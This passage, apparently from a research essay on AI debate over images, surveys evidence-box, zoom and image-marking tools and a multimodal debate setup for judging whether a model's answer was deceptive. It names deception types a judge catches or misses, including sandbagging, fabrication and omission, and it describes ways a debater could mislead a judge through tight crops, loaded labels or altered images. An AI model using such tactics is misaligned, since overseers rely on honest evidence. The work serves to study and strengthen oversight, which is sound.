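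Each model received the diagram, the question and the correct answer, and had to draw boxes around the evidence. Iyengar and colleagues scored the boxes in three ways. The first score uses only the best match between any of the model's boxes and any reference box. The second is the IoU of two regions, one formed by merging all the model's boxes and the other by merging all the reference boxes. The third, an F1 score, penalizes both missed evidence and unnecessary boxes.

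Models did much better at finding one relevant region than at finding all of them. On one collection of maps, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an IoU of 53.7% for its best box but 28.4% for the merged regions. Its F1 score on those maps was 21.8%, the highest on any of the six collections. The highest F1 score on charts was 9.5%, from Kimi K2.5, and the highest on circuit diagrams was 5.7%, from Gemini 3 Pro.

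One chart question required subtracting an unfavourable rating of 28 from a favourable rating of 64 for 1985. None of the eight models marked both data points precisely. They boxed titles, axes or entire trend lines instead. In a debate, a judge who saw only those boxes could confirm that the chart was about the right subject but couldn't check the subtraction.

Asking Claude Opus 4.6 to look at the maps again and revise its boxes helped with individual boxes but not with completeness. The score for its best box rose from 51.1% to 58.4%, while its F1 score fell from 22.9% to 22.3%. The instructions may partly explain this, because they told the model never to remove a box and to include too many rather than too few, while the reference sets contained as few boxes as possible.

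These scores are now out of date, and poor coordinates probably account for some of the failures. Claude Opus 4.6 was the weakest of the 17 models at drawing boxes in Hodan and colleagues' test, so it may have correctly selected the colour key as evidence but put the box in the wrong place. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10.9% for its best box on the same maps, although its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61% in Hodan and colleagues' test. Hodan and colleagues used each model family's own box format where it had one, while Iyengar and colleagues asked every model for pixel positions, widths and heights, which may have put some of them at a disadvantage.

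People don't always agree on what counts as enough evidence either. Iyengar and colleagues found that annotators agreed on whether a set of regions covered every step of the reasoning 87% of the time for charts (a kappa of 0.66) and 73% of the time for circuits (0.46). They acknowledge that different sets of regions can be equally valid, so a judge shouldn't penalise a debater just for leaving out a region that another person would have included.

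*CiteVQA* (2026), a test of evidence in documents, separates crucial from supplementary evidence, a distinction that could help in debate. Its strictest score requires both a correct answer and good evidence for it. In a debate about the map, both states and the colour key would be crucial, while the map's title would be supplementary. Leaving out a region should count against a debater only if that region is crucial.

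Since Iyengar and colleagues told the models the correct answer, their test can't show how a model would have reached that answer by itself. A debater likewise has an answer to defend before it picks any boxes. To find out whether an answer depended on a region, someone has to change the region and see if the answer changes.

### Comparing the regions that different models choose

Two models can give the same answer based on different parts of an image. In *Seeing Before Agreeing*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models 300 questions about fine visual details and had each model draw a box around its evidence. They then sorted the questions by whether the answers agreed and whether the boxes overlapped. When the answers differed, they used the majority's answer.

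| Answers | Boxes | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | Overlapping | 107 | 86% |
| All the same | Not all overlapping | 85 | 78% |
| Different | Not all overlapping | 108 | 53% |

With so few questions, the gap between 86% and 78% could easily be due to chance. More strikingly, the models never disagreed about an answer when all their boxes overlapped. Perhaps most honest disagreements over these images came from looking in different places. But all three models can choose the same answer and the same region and still be wrong, as they were for 15 of the 107 answers in the top row.

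Wang and colleagues then built a system called EAGLE, in which models check each other's evidence. It works in these steps:

1. A small language model reads the question and decides whether the evidence should be one object, several related objects, the whole scene, or a precise detail such as a word or number.
2. Each of the three models answers, boxes its evidence and writes one short claim about what the boxes show.
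3. A program compares the boxes. For two models to match, every box from each of them must have an IoU above 0.4 with some box from the other. The small language model also checks that their claims are compatible.
4. If all the answers and evidence match, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the models see each other's answers, boxes and claims, look at the image again and revise.
5. If they still don't all match, the system chooses the most popular answer whose supporters agree on the evidence. If there isn't one, it uses the ordinary vote.

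In one example, three models had to name the colour of a backpack. Two drew a box around the backpack and answered grey. The third mistook a white chair for the backpack and answered white, but changed its answer after seeing the others' boxes.

EAGLE averaged 72.7% accuracy over six collections of questions. The best rival system, which used extra visual tools, averaged 70.2%, and the same three models exchanging only text and then voting averaged 69.6%. When Wang and colleagues removed the boxes and kept only written descriptions of the evidence, accuracy on four of the collections fell from 80.7% to 77.5%. Removing the step that decides what kind of evidence to box lowered accuracy almost as much. The boxes seem to help, provided the models first work out what kind of evidence to box.

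They helped less with small details. On a set of questions that require searching large or crowded images, EAGLE scored 33.0%, slightly below the 33.5% that one of its three models scored alone. The matching rule may be partly responsible. If two models found the 20-pixel lamp but their boxes were 5 pixels apart in each direction, the IoU would be 0.39 and the program would treat the boxes as marking different things.

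EAGLE's models cooperate, whereas a debater that has to argue for green could box the same lamp as its opponent and lie about the colour. Comparing the boxes would still separate disagreements about location from those about appearance. If the boxes overlap but the claims conflict, the debaters disagree about what the region shows. If the boxes are far apart, the debaters may be describing different objects, and the judge should find out which one the question is about before considering its colour. A program should also check whether one box lies inside the other, since a tight box around the lamp and a wider box around the signal have a low IoU but don't conflict.

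### Tying each step of an argument to a region

Longer arguments need evidence for their intermediate steps as well as the final answer. In *Look as You Think*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a page number and draw a box for each step that refers to something in a document. Asked how many patients took part in a study, for example, the model can box the section on patients, then the relevant table, and finally the rows that list 204 men and 27 women. A reader can check the answer by following the boxes and adding the two numbers.

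The model first trained on a small set of examples that people had checked, then went through reinforcement learning. It received rewards for a correct answer, for a final box with an IoU above 0.5, and for following the format. A separate program cut out each box and measured how well the picture matched the sentence that cited it. The model received a further reward for its steps only if every box matched its sentence well enough, the boxes didn't overlap too much, and the answer was sufficiently accurate.

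On single Wikipedia pages, training raised the share of final boxes that reached an IoU of 0.5 from 2.2% to 53.7%, and the share of correct answers from 60.4% to 73.6%. On pages from scientific papers, accurate boxes rose from 3.8% to 49.9% and correct answers from 36.9% to 45.4%. Even after training, the model gave a correct answer with a box below 0.5 IoU on at least 19.9% of the Wikipedia questions, so a wrong region is weak evidence that a debater's answer is wrong.

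Both restrictions on the reward for steps mattered. Without the limit on overlap, the model tended to cite the same large regions repeatedly. The condition on the answer mattered most when the model had to search three Wikipedia pages. Liu, Luo and colleagues first removed the direct rewards for correct answers and final boxes, which left 59.0% of answers correct. When they also rewarded steps regardless of the answer, the match between sentences and crops rose from 67.1% to 81.7%, but correct answers fell to 31.7%. On single pages from scientific papers, the same change had almost no effect on answers.

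Rewarding debaters for claims that fit their crops risks teaching them to make accurate but irrelevant claims. A debater could box the silver car, correctly call it silver and never mention the lamp. Every claim would match its evidence, but none would help the judge determine the colour of the light.

### When an accurate box misleads

A debater can mislead the judge with a box that fits its object perfectly. The opponent then needs to show what the box leaves out, and the simplest way is usually to propose another box.

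If one debater's box is too tight, the other can propose a larger one. For example, if debater A boxes a red lamp that faces another road, debater B can propose a box that also shows the pole, the direction the signal faces and the lanes below it.

**The box is on the wrong object.** If the question is about the nearest traffic light and A boxes one further down the road, B should propose a rival box around the nearer light. The judge may still have trouble deciding which is closer, and shouldn't rely too much on the debaters' estimates. In Hodan and colleagues' test, the three leading models had median errors of at most 0.6 degrees in an object's direction, but between 7% and 18% in its distance.

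**A box may show only half of a comparison.** In the debate about hospital beds, a debater could box only Georgia and point out how dark it is. The opponent should then box New Jersey and the colour key too.

**The box is too big.** A box around the entire junction contains all the relevant evidence, but also so much else that the judge may overlook the lamp. B can propose a smaller box inside it. A limit on box size would also help, with an exception for claims about the whole scene.

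A debater that boxes four signals when its claim is about one can later say it meant whichever one suits it. In Hodan and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra drew several boxes for 10% of the descriptions that fitted only one object, so a debater can also draw extra boxes without intending to mislead. The rules can require one box for each object that a claim mentions, with a label that the debater can't change later.

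The opponent can abuse these responses too. If A has correctly boxed the lit lamp, B might propose a larger box in which the lamp is hard to see, or a rival box around a green shop sign. The system should therefore keep showing the original box next to the new one and make B state what the new box adds. B's statement should give the judge something to look for in the larger box, such as "The signal faces the side road", rather than only object that "A's crop lacks context".

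## Letting debaters crop, zoom and mark the image

A box around a lamp shows the judge where to look, but it doesn't make the lamp any clearer. Zooming in can help a judge who can't make out the lamp in the full photo, and a debater who would otherwise have to guess.

### What zooming recovers

Suppose a detail is 80 pixels wide in a photo 4,000 pixels wide. If the system shrinks the photo to 1,000 pixels before the model receives it, the detail shrinks to 20 pixels. Cropping the original file keeps the detail at 80 pixels, whereas enlarging a crop from the shrunken copy can't restore the lost pixels.

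The loss of detail depends on the model. Anthropic sets a lower size limit for Claude models before version 4.7, so they receive the street photo at only 1,456 by 819 pixels. This shrinks the 20-pixel lamp to less than 8 pixels across, compared with about 13 for newer models. If the debaters are new models and the judge is an old one, the judge sees the whole photo but sees the lamp in much less detail than the debaters do. An optional setting rejects oversized images instead of shrinking them, which would at least alert whoever runs the debate.

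Zooming also spreads a detail over more of the blocks in which a model processes an image. *Giving Claude a zoom tool for reading fine image detail* (Yasser and Abrams, 2025) describes a tool that does both. The model gives the corners of a region in the copy it received. A program converts them to positions in the original, cuts out the region and enlarges it to the largest size the model accepts. For the 48-by-96-pixel crop of the traffic signal, that would be 1,288 by 2,576 pixels. The lamp would be about 537 pixels across and span 19 blocks instead of less than half of one.

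Their main demonstration suggests that enlarging an image can help even when shrinking has removed no detail. They drew a chart of monthly production with six lines and asked which of two lines was higher at month 48. The chart was small enough for Claude Fable 5 to receive every pixel, but the two lines were only about 8 pixels apart at that month, near a point where they crossed. The model chose the wrong line in 36 of 40 attempts without the tool and the right line in all 40 with it. In the attempt they print, the model's last crop was 50 pixels square, which the tool would enlarge until the lines were about 310 pixels apart.

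A model can still misread an enlarged image, though. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, got the same question right only once in ten attempts with the tool. A judge weaker than the debaters could also misread a good crop.

### How much current models gain

In July 2026, Yasser and Abrams tested the tool on Chartography, a set of 100 questions about dense real-world charts. With the tool, Claude Fable 5's score rose from 29% to 73%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 13% to 44%. The average cost per question rose from $0.08 to $0.95 for Fable and from $0.02 to $0.64 for Sonnet, because each zoom sends the conversation to the model again with another image. A debate with two debaters and several rounds would multiply this cost.

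Newer models need the zoom tool less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scores 73.4% on Chartography without tools, about the same as Claude Fable 5 scored with zooming. The test conditions may differ, but the value of a zoom tool depends on who uses it, and the judge may gain more from a crop than the debater who chose it.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash can zoom in on an image by writing and running short programs. Doshi (2026), in *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash*, reports that this gives a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. The model zooms in on small details unprompted, but often needs a prompt to rotate an image. It can also draw on the image. When asked to count the fingers on a hand, it put a numbered box around each one. Such marks would be useful in a debate about how many cars are queuing, because an opponent could point to a car with no number or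 two numbers.

Giving a model a tool can also lower its accuracy. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on six benchmarks that mostly involve finding details in large images. Qwen3-VL, which already had training with a crop tool, scored 53.0% without the tool and 61.2% with it. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such training, fell from 48.4% to 42.2%. Its accuracy was almost as low (42.6%) when the instructions described the tool but the model couldn't use it, so the description itself seems to have caused most of the drop.

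They then trained both models to answer questions with the tool available. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy without the tool rose to 63.6%, but the same training with no tool raised it to 64.4%. The other model showed the same pattern. Over 70% of the change during training came from getting better at the questions in general. With the tool itself, the models mainly learned to keep it from hurting their accuracy, and they improved little at using it to solve questions they couldn't otherwise answer.

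The remaining failures are instructive. The researchers looked at 370 questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training, with or without the tool. In 271 of them it never zoomed, and in a sample of 100 of these they judged that it should have done so 82 times. It zoomed in the other 99:

| What went wrong after zooming | Questions | Who could catch it in a debate |
|---|---|---|
| The model cropped the wrong place | 52 | An opponent who proposes another crop |
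| The crop was right, but the model misread it | 37 | An opponent or judge who reads the crop correctly |
| The crop was right, but the detail was still too hard to see | 10 | Probably nobody, without a better photo |

A system that guarantees the origin of its crops would have certified all 99 as genuine. The table suggests that an opponent who saw the image more accurately could have corrected the mistake in about nine cases out of ten. These proportions won't carry over to today's best debaters, because the models were small and the questions unusually hard.

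### Correct answers with irrelevant crops

A model can also zoom in on the wrong place and still answer correctly. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined two open models that crop images while they reason, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner. For each question a model had answered correctly, GPT-4o judged whether any of the model's crops contained an object the question was about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and only 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's. This was a generous standard, since one relevant crop was enough, even if it showed only one of two objects the question mentioned.

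They suspect that the models guess from the answer options, and that training encourages this by rewarding a correct answer, or merely the use of a tool, no matter what the crop shows. They therefore trained their own model with an extra reward for useful crops. A second model gives this reward after seeing only the question and the crop, so a persuasive explanation can't earn it for a crop of the wrong thing. A judge could do something similar by looking at each crop before reading what the debater says about it.

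*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found that the images models produced while reasoning were often insufficient to answer the question, and that the models made little use of them. It proposes training models to select evidence that supports the right answer by itself and contains nothing unnecessary. The second requirement is probably too strict for debate, where a judge may need the surroundings to see, for example, that a red lamp is on the back of a car.

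A debater can zoom in privately to improve its answer or publicly to show the judge evidence. Debater A might look at ten regions of the street photo before speaking and show the judge only one. The other nine may have improved A's answer, but the judge can't see them. If the system logs them, B could ask to see a crop that A looked at and chose not to show. But A might then avoid looking at regions that might hurt its case, so it's not clear that disclosure should be automatic.

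### Operations that bring in another model's mistakes

Some image tools only rearrange or mark the pixels in the photo. Others use a separate model to interpret the photo, so the judge has to trust that model as well.

| Operation | What the result depends on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crop | The photo and the chosen box | It leaves out the surroundings |
| Enlarge by repeating pixels | The photo | The edges of large pixels can look like edges in the scene |
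| Draw a box, point or line | The photo and the debater's coordinates | It marks the wrong object or carries a loaded label |
| Estimate depth | A model's estimate of how far away each part of the scene is | It puts a distant signal in front of a near one |
| Segment | A model's estimate of an object's outline | It merges a lamp with the glow around it |
| Upscale with a generative model | A model's prediction of missing detail | It draws a sharp number that the camera never recorded |

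A tool belongs in the first group if its result follows from the photo by a simple rule that anyone can check, and doesn't also depend on what a model learned from other images. Repeatability isn't enough, because a depth model with fixed settings may produce exactly the same map every time and still be wrong. A depth map can be a useful argument about which signal is nearest, but the record should name the model and treat its output as testimony.

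Ordinary enlargement is between these extremes. The tool that Yasser and Abrams describe uses Lanczos resampling, which calculates each new pixel from a weighted mix of its neighbours. The result looks smoother than repeated pixels but can have faint halos beside sharp edges. The tool also returns crops as JPEGs to keep requests small, with a setting that preserves full colour detail because the usual one can smear thin coloured lines. Anthropic warns that repeated lossy compression can harm a model's reading of an image. These effects matter little for a chart label, but for a disputed lamp a few pixels wide, it's safer to repeat pixels and use a lossless format.

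Letting debaters run their own code is riskier, because a program that can crop a photo can also turn a red lamp green, and the output may look like any other crop. A debate system can still let debaters use code privately to examine a copy, as long as everything the judge sees comes from a short list of approved operations on the original.

A long debate can also run into image size limits. When a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, including those from earlier turns, a stricter size limit applies to all of them, and Anthropic advises keeping each image's width and height to 3,000 pixels or less. The street photo is 3,840 pixels wide, so sending it to the judge could work in round one but fail once the debaters had added 20 crops.

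### A debate with marked images

Fang and colleagues ran the most direct test of these tools in a debate, published in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. One debater argues that a third model's answer to a user's request about an image was deceptive, and the other argues that it wasn't. The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

Each statement in the debate has two parts, a written argument and a list of image operations. A debate works like this:

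1. The debaters receive the image, the user's request, the third model's answer and its written reasoning.
2. The debater who alleges deception makes an argument and gives the coordinates and a short label for each mark.
3. The system applies these operations to the original image and adds the result to the record.
4. The other debater sees the argument and the marked image, and replies in the same way.
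5. After the last round, the judge receives the original case and the whole debate with its marked images, and decides whether the answer was deceptive.

The debaters never supply an altered picture. They can choose where to put a box, but the system draws it. Their instructions also say that every claim about the image needs an operation, that nobody may repeat one, and that they should use as few as possible. Fang and colleagues express the debater's aim as a score:

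score = 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, minus λ × the number of operations

Here λ is the penalty for each operation. If λ were 0.1, a debater who won with four boxes would score 0.6. Debaters in the experiments were not trained on this score, only asked to follow the idea. In training, the penalty could discourage a debater from spamming the judge with boxes, but it would also lower the score of an honest debater who had to refute many false claims.

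The full toolkit can draw boxes, points and lines, zoom in, estimate depth and segment objects. To limit costs, the large-scale experiments used only the drawing tools, so the headline results do not measure the effect of zooming. The judge saw every mark on the original image.

The labels are a weakness of the design. In the debate over the article about the boy in the field, both debaters boxed the same plants, but one labelled them "uprooted weeds" and the other "gathered vegetation". A judge who sees "uprooted weeds" printed on a photo may mistake a debater's claim for part of the evidence. Neutral labels such as A1 and B1 would avoid this, and the debaters could keep their descriptions in the argument.

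The test also differs from the debates that most need verified crops, because the judge can see the whole image and read the third model's reasoning, and neither debater knows anything the judge doesn't. The experiment therefore can't show whether a debater could deceive a blind judge about a photo. Adhikari and Lapata used a blind judge, but their debaters defended answers they believed and couldn't show it the image.

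### How much the marks added

Fang and colleagues compared five methods on 582 cases from MM-DeceptionBench, their collection of situations that encourage a model to mislead. In direct prompting, a model gives a verdict immediately. The second method has it reason step by step first, and the third takes the majority of three verdicts. The other two methods are debates, one in words alone and one in which the debaters also mark the image. The table shows how often each method's verdicts matched the human labels.

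| Model | Direct | Step by step | Majority vote | Debate in words | Debate with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 47.3% | 59.0% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.8% | 80.5% | 80.0% | 79.9% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 76.1% | 75.9% | 77.5% | 74.5% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.6% | 63.0% | 69.2% | 72.0% | 77.3% |

Debate with images had the highest accuracy for every model. GPT-4o improved the most over direct prompting, by 14.5 points, but most of that gain came from the debate itself. Debate in words alone had already reached 73.5%, and the marks added the other 2.5 points. Across the four models, the marks added between 2.3 and 5.5 points.

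GPT-4o also started from a very low score. A judge who always answered "deceptive" would have matched 71% of the human labels, about ten points more than GPT-4o's direct answers did. GPT-4o's agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) rose from 0.30 with direct prompting to 0.43 with a debate in words and 0.46 with a debate with marks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, kappa was 0.52 with marks, the same as with step-by-step reasoning or a majority vote, which both use less computation.

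With 582 cases, a gain of 2.5 points could easily be noise. If we treat the two sets of verdicts as independent samples, the standard error of the difference for GPT-4o is:

√(0.760 × 0.240 ÷ 582 + 0.735 × 0.265 ÷ 582) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

The gain is therefore about one standard error, and researchers usually look for about two before they rule out chance. The same calculation for each model gives:

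| Model | Gain over direct prompting | Gain over debate in words | Second gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 points | 2.5 points | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.4 points | 2.3 points | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.9 points | 5.5 points | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.7 points | 5.3 points | 2.1 |

This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Both methods were tested on the same 582 cases, so the standard error depends on how many verdicts changed. GPT-4o's gain amounts to about 15 cases. If the marks corrected 51 verdicts and made 36 others wrong, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and the gain would be slightly more than one and a half times that. The preprint gives no confidence intervals. The marks probably helped a little, since all four comparisons showed a gain, but how much they helped any one model is uncertain.

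Marking the image may not help much in this task. Fang and colleagues test for deception by comparing a model's answer with its written reasoning, so a debater can often make the case from those two texts alone. For example, Gemini wrote in its reasoning about the exam papers that it would give a false location, and drawing a box on the image could not make the deception any clearer.

They also ran the methods on the image-dependent questions in HallusionBench, an older benchmark that uses visual illusions. Marks added only 0.5 to 2.2 points to a debate in words. But the debaters worked together towards the right answer instead of defending assigned sides, so this isn't a good test of how well marks work when a debater lies.

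On PKU-SafeRLHF-V, which asks which of two responses is safer and where the image is mostly background, the marks raised accuracy for two models and lowered it for the other two. The average gap between confidence and accuracy also grew, from 0.08 to 0.14 for GPT-4o and from 0.13 to 0.22 for Qwen2.5-VL. Perhaps a marked image makes a judge more confident even when the marks aren't relevant. That would be a serious side effect in a debate, where a confident verdict may be the only output anyone reads.

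Marks also make a debate slower and more expensive. On Qwen2.5-VL, a debate with images took 6.3 seconds per case and cost 5.5 times as much as a direct answer, while a debate in words took 3.5 seconds and cost 3.4 times as much. All four models are now well behind the best available, so the accuracy figures are mostly useful for comparing the methods.

### Which tools and how many rounds

Fang and colleagues then let two debaters use one tool at a time, for two rounds:

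| Tools available | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, points and lines | 71.2% | 76.0% |
| Zoom | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Depth estimation | 69.9% | 76.0% |
| Segmentation | 69.8% | 76.8% |
| All of them | 68.4% | 76.9% |

Zoom was the best single tool for both models. It makes sense that a simple operation would beat a depth map here, but the lead is small. GPT-4o's results are all within 1.2 points of each other, too close to rank the tools reliably. Qwen2.5-VL scored 4.9 points lower with every tool than with only zoom, a gap of almost two standard errors. Fang and colleagues call this a "selection tax", the drop in performance from having to choose among too many tools. A much smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL had similar trouble with the description of a crop tool. A short list of tools is safer for a weak debater, and it also keeps out tools that introduce another model's errors.

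The number of marks had only a modest effect on accuracy. As the number of operations each Qwen2.5-VL debater had to use increased from zero to seven, accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.9%, with ups and downs in between. Some of the required marks were presumably added only to meet the quota.

More rounds didn't reliably help either. With two to six debaters, a second round raised accuracy by 3 to 16 points. A third round helped groups of two and five but hurt groups of three, four and six. Five debaters reached the best result, 82.3%, after three rounds, but fell to 78.9% after five. The 82.3% is probably partly due to luck, since it is the best of 25 combinations.

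These figures also complicate the main comparison, where GPT-4o's 76.0% matches its result after two rounds but Qwen2.5-VL's 77.3% matches its result after three. After two rounds, Qwen2.5-VL scored 73.2% in one experiment and 71.2% in another that seems to have had the same set-up. If its debate in words, which scored 72.0%, lasted only two rounds, most of its apparent gain from marks could have come from the third round. Anyone repeating the experiment should keep the number of rounds equal.

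The number of debaters on each side had a much larger effect. The verdict matched the human label 79.4% of the time when two debaters alleged deception and one denied it, but only 65.1% of the time when one alleged it and two denied it. This 14-point gap appeared even though the judge had instructions to weigh the arguments and ignore how many debaters supported each side. Since most of the cases were labelled "deceptive", extra accusers would raise accuracy even if they pointed out nothing new. A debate about a photo should have equal numbers on both sides, because a majority could persuade the judge to disregard what is visible in the crop.

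Results also varied with the kind of deception. In the run that scored 77.3%, the judge caught 93% of deliberate omissions and 85% of fabrications but only 46% of sandbagging, where a model pretends to be less capable than it is. A box can show the judge litter that an article left out, but not how well the model could have read the image if it had tried. The judge also wrongly labeled 14 of 30 honest answers in the sycophancy category as deceptive, apparently because it mistook politeness for flattery.

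### Is lying more expensive when debaters have to point?

Fang and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons to expect image operations to help. One is about how much information about the image survives a debate. They measure this by mutual information, written I, which is how much one thing reveals about another. Their claim is:

I(x; D_n) ≥ I(x; D_n^text) + Σ γ^(n−k) · I(x; E_k | D_(k−1)), summed over rounds k = 2 to n

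Here x is the image, D_n is the record after n rounds, D_n^text is the record of a text-only debate, and E_k is the set of image operations in round k. The share of information kept from one round to the next is γ, a number between 0 and 1. In a text-only debate, each statement supposedly depends only on the one before it. If γ were 0.8, about half of the information in the opening statement would remain by the fourth round (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Each image operation is applied to the original image and adds new information.

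The whispering model doesn't fit their own debates, because the debaters can look at the image in every round and the judge receives both the image and the whole record. Since the record only grows, it can't lose information about the image, although a judge may overlook some of it. The argument would be more relevant to a blind judge, who depends on what the debaters pass on. Even then, more information wouldn't ensure a correct verdict, because a genuine crop of a tail light also reveals something about the photo.

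Their other claim is that a lie about visible content needs more evidence than the truth:

evidence needed for the lie ≥ evidence needed for the truth + Δ, where Δ is greater than 0

Their reasons are that a liar has to leave out contradictory evidence, steer attention away from where it appears, and keep the false pieces consistent. These difficulties are plausible, and Irving and colleagues had a similar intuition about debate in general. But the formula assumes that Δ is positive, which is what it needs to establish, and doesn't determine how large Δ is. The experiments didn't measure how many operations a true or false claim required.

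Lying doesn't always take more operations than telling the truth. In the street photo, A can support "the light is red" with one crop of the signal. B can support "the light is green" with one crop of a green shop sign, and A then needs a second, wider crop to show that it is a sign. B can also invent a cyclist without cropping anything, unless the rules make B point to it. Whether lying takes more operations seems to depend on the rules about who must show what. Researchers could test this by assigning debaters true and false claims about the same photos and counting how many operations each side needs to convince the judge.

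## Settling a disputed claim step by step

A false claim is easier to challenge if the debater has to point to a region of the image. The procedure below combines this requirement with verified crops and ideas from the theory of debate. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, though there is some evidence about its parts.

1. Each debater splits its argument into single perceptual claims.
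2. The opponent accepts or disputes each claim in order, and the debate goes to the first disputed claim that could change the answer.
3. The debater with the burden of proof marks a region, and the system shows the judge a crop of it.
4. The opponent concedes, or answers with a crop of its own and states what it adds.
5. The judge rules that the claim is true, false or undecidable from this photo.
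6. If the answer is still open, the debate moves to the next disputed claim.

"The nearest traffic light is red" contains at least three claims: that a certain signal is the nearest, that its top lamp is lit, and that the lit lamp is red. If the debaters take the claims in this order, they will discover any disagreement about which signal is nearest before they argue about its colour.

Some disputes don't affect the answer. If B denies that the car below the signal is silver, the judge can ask whether the answer would change if B were right, and skip the claim if it wouldn't.

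The judge should wait for the opponent's reply even if the first crop looks convincing. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one debater suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. This seems to settle the matter, but the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A debate should therefore end when a debater no longer believes it can change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels ready to decide. In the street photo, A might show a crop of a red lamp, and B might reply with a wider crop in which the signal seems to face the side road. A can then accept or dispute the new claim that the signal faces the side road, under the same rules.

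The judge also needs a way to say that the photo doesn't settle a claim. Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt for judging image debates that tells the judge to read the image itself, but also to pick one of the debaters' answers. A judge with those instructions has to guess when the lamp is a blur or every debater is wrong.

But if the third ruling, "undecidable", gave each debater half the points, a debater about to lose would steer the debate towards the blurriest part of the photo. One solution is to score an undecidable claim against whoever had to prove it but still record it as undecided, so that the final verdict can be that the photo doesn't answer the question.

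### Who has to point to what

In their theoretical analysis, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with an algorithm that can only make quick checks, and treat a debate as a series of alternating choices. A single region containing a cyclist is enough to prove the claim "There is a cyclist" and to refute "There is no cyclist", which is a claim about every region. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whichever debater could settle the dispute by pointing to a single region.

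| Claim | First move | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cyclist | The claimant marks the cyclist | The opponent states what is there instead |
| There is no cyclist | The opponent marks a supposed cyclist | The claimant states what is there instead |
| All the parked cars are silver | The opponent marks one that isn't | The claimant shows that it is silver or isn't parked |
| The lit lamp is red | The claimant marks the lamp | The opponent shows a wider crop or another lamp |
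| This is the nearest signal | The claimant marks the signal | The opponent marks a nearer one |
| There are 212 cars | The claimant gives a count for each half of the photo | The opponent disputes one half |

Both debaters must be allowed to show crops of empty areas, because a rule against showing empty pixels probably kept some lies in the handwritten-digit game from being exposed.

An unanswered challenge is weaker evidence than a good crop. If B can't point to a cyclist, the judge learns only that B didn't find one, and both debaters may have missed one in the shadows. B could also waste time by marking lamp-posts as possible cyclists. Allowing only a few challenges per claim, or penalizing each one that fails, would discourage this.

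The claim about the nearest signal takes two choices to settle, because A picks a signal and B may then pick any rival. Irving and colleagues show that each further round lets the same quick judge settle harder questions, if both sides play perfectly. With enough rounds, the judge can settle how many objects are in a collection far too large to go through, as long as the judge can check any single one of them.

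### Halving a disputed count

One example is a dispute over the number of primes below some enormous number. One debater states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. The other debater says which half is wrong. They keep halving until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Otherwise, the judge only has to add and subtract.

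The same method works for objects in a photo. Suppose an aerial photo of a car park is 4,096 pixels wide and 4,096 high. Debater A claims that it shows 212 cars and debater B claims 205. The system cuts the photo down the middle, and A commits to 118 cars on the left and 94 on the right. B would say 112 and 93. B thinks both of A's counts are wrong but has to dispute only one, and chooses the left. The next cut is horizontal, and the cuts keep alternating:

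| Cut | Disputed piece (pixels) | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 × 4,096 | 212 | 205 |
| 1 | 2,048 × 4,096 | 118 | 112 |
| 2 | 2,048 × 2,048 | 71 | 66 |
| 3 | 1,024 × 2,048 | 40 | 36 |
| 4 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 22 | 19 |
| 5 | 512 × 1,024 | 13 | 11 |
| 6 | 512 × 512 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 256 × 512 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 256 × 256 | 3 | 2 |

Eight cuts narrow the dispute about 212 cars to whether one car exists. The judge now has a square that covers 1/256 of the photo, in which A says there are three cars and B says there are two. A has to mark three separate cars, and B has to say what is wrong with one of the marks. For example, the mark might be on a skip, or on a car that A has already marked.

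A can't avoid this by arranging its numbers cleverly. A's two counts must add up to its total, and so must the true counts. Therefore:

(A's left count − true left count) + (A's right count − true right count) = A's total − true total

If the true total is 205, the right-hand side is 7, so the two errors on the left-hand side can't both be zero. At least one half is wrong, and the same argument applies when the system cuts that half again. Whether A puts all seven extra cars in one corner or spreads them around, B can always trace at least one of them down to the last square.

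The judge's work grows only logarithmically with the size of the photo, so doubling the width and height would add just two cuts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, no debate can do fundamentally better than this when the answer depends on every bit of the input. Counting cars presumably meets that condition, since any part of the photo could contain one.

The ruling on the last square doesn't settle the total. If the square contains two cars, A has made a false claim, but the true total could be 206, because nobody has tested B's 205. To test it, the debaters can swap roles, with B committing to a count for each half and A disputing those counts. A could also lose with a correct total if it counted one car too many on the left and one too few on the right. And if B disputes a half that A counted correctly, A's false total goes unrefuted, so the method depends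 on an opponent who knows where the mistake is.

A useful first step is to check whether the exact number matters. If the question is whether the car park holds more than 200 cars, A and B already agree.

If A can place points accurately, numbering all 212 cars at the start would be quicker than halving, because B could go straight to a false or repeated mark. Halving is more useful for a crowd of thousands, where a model might not be able to mark every person.

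### Cars on the dividing line

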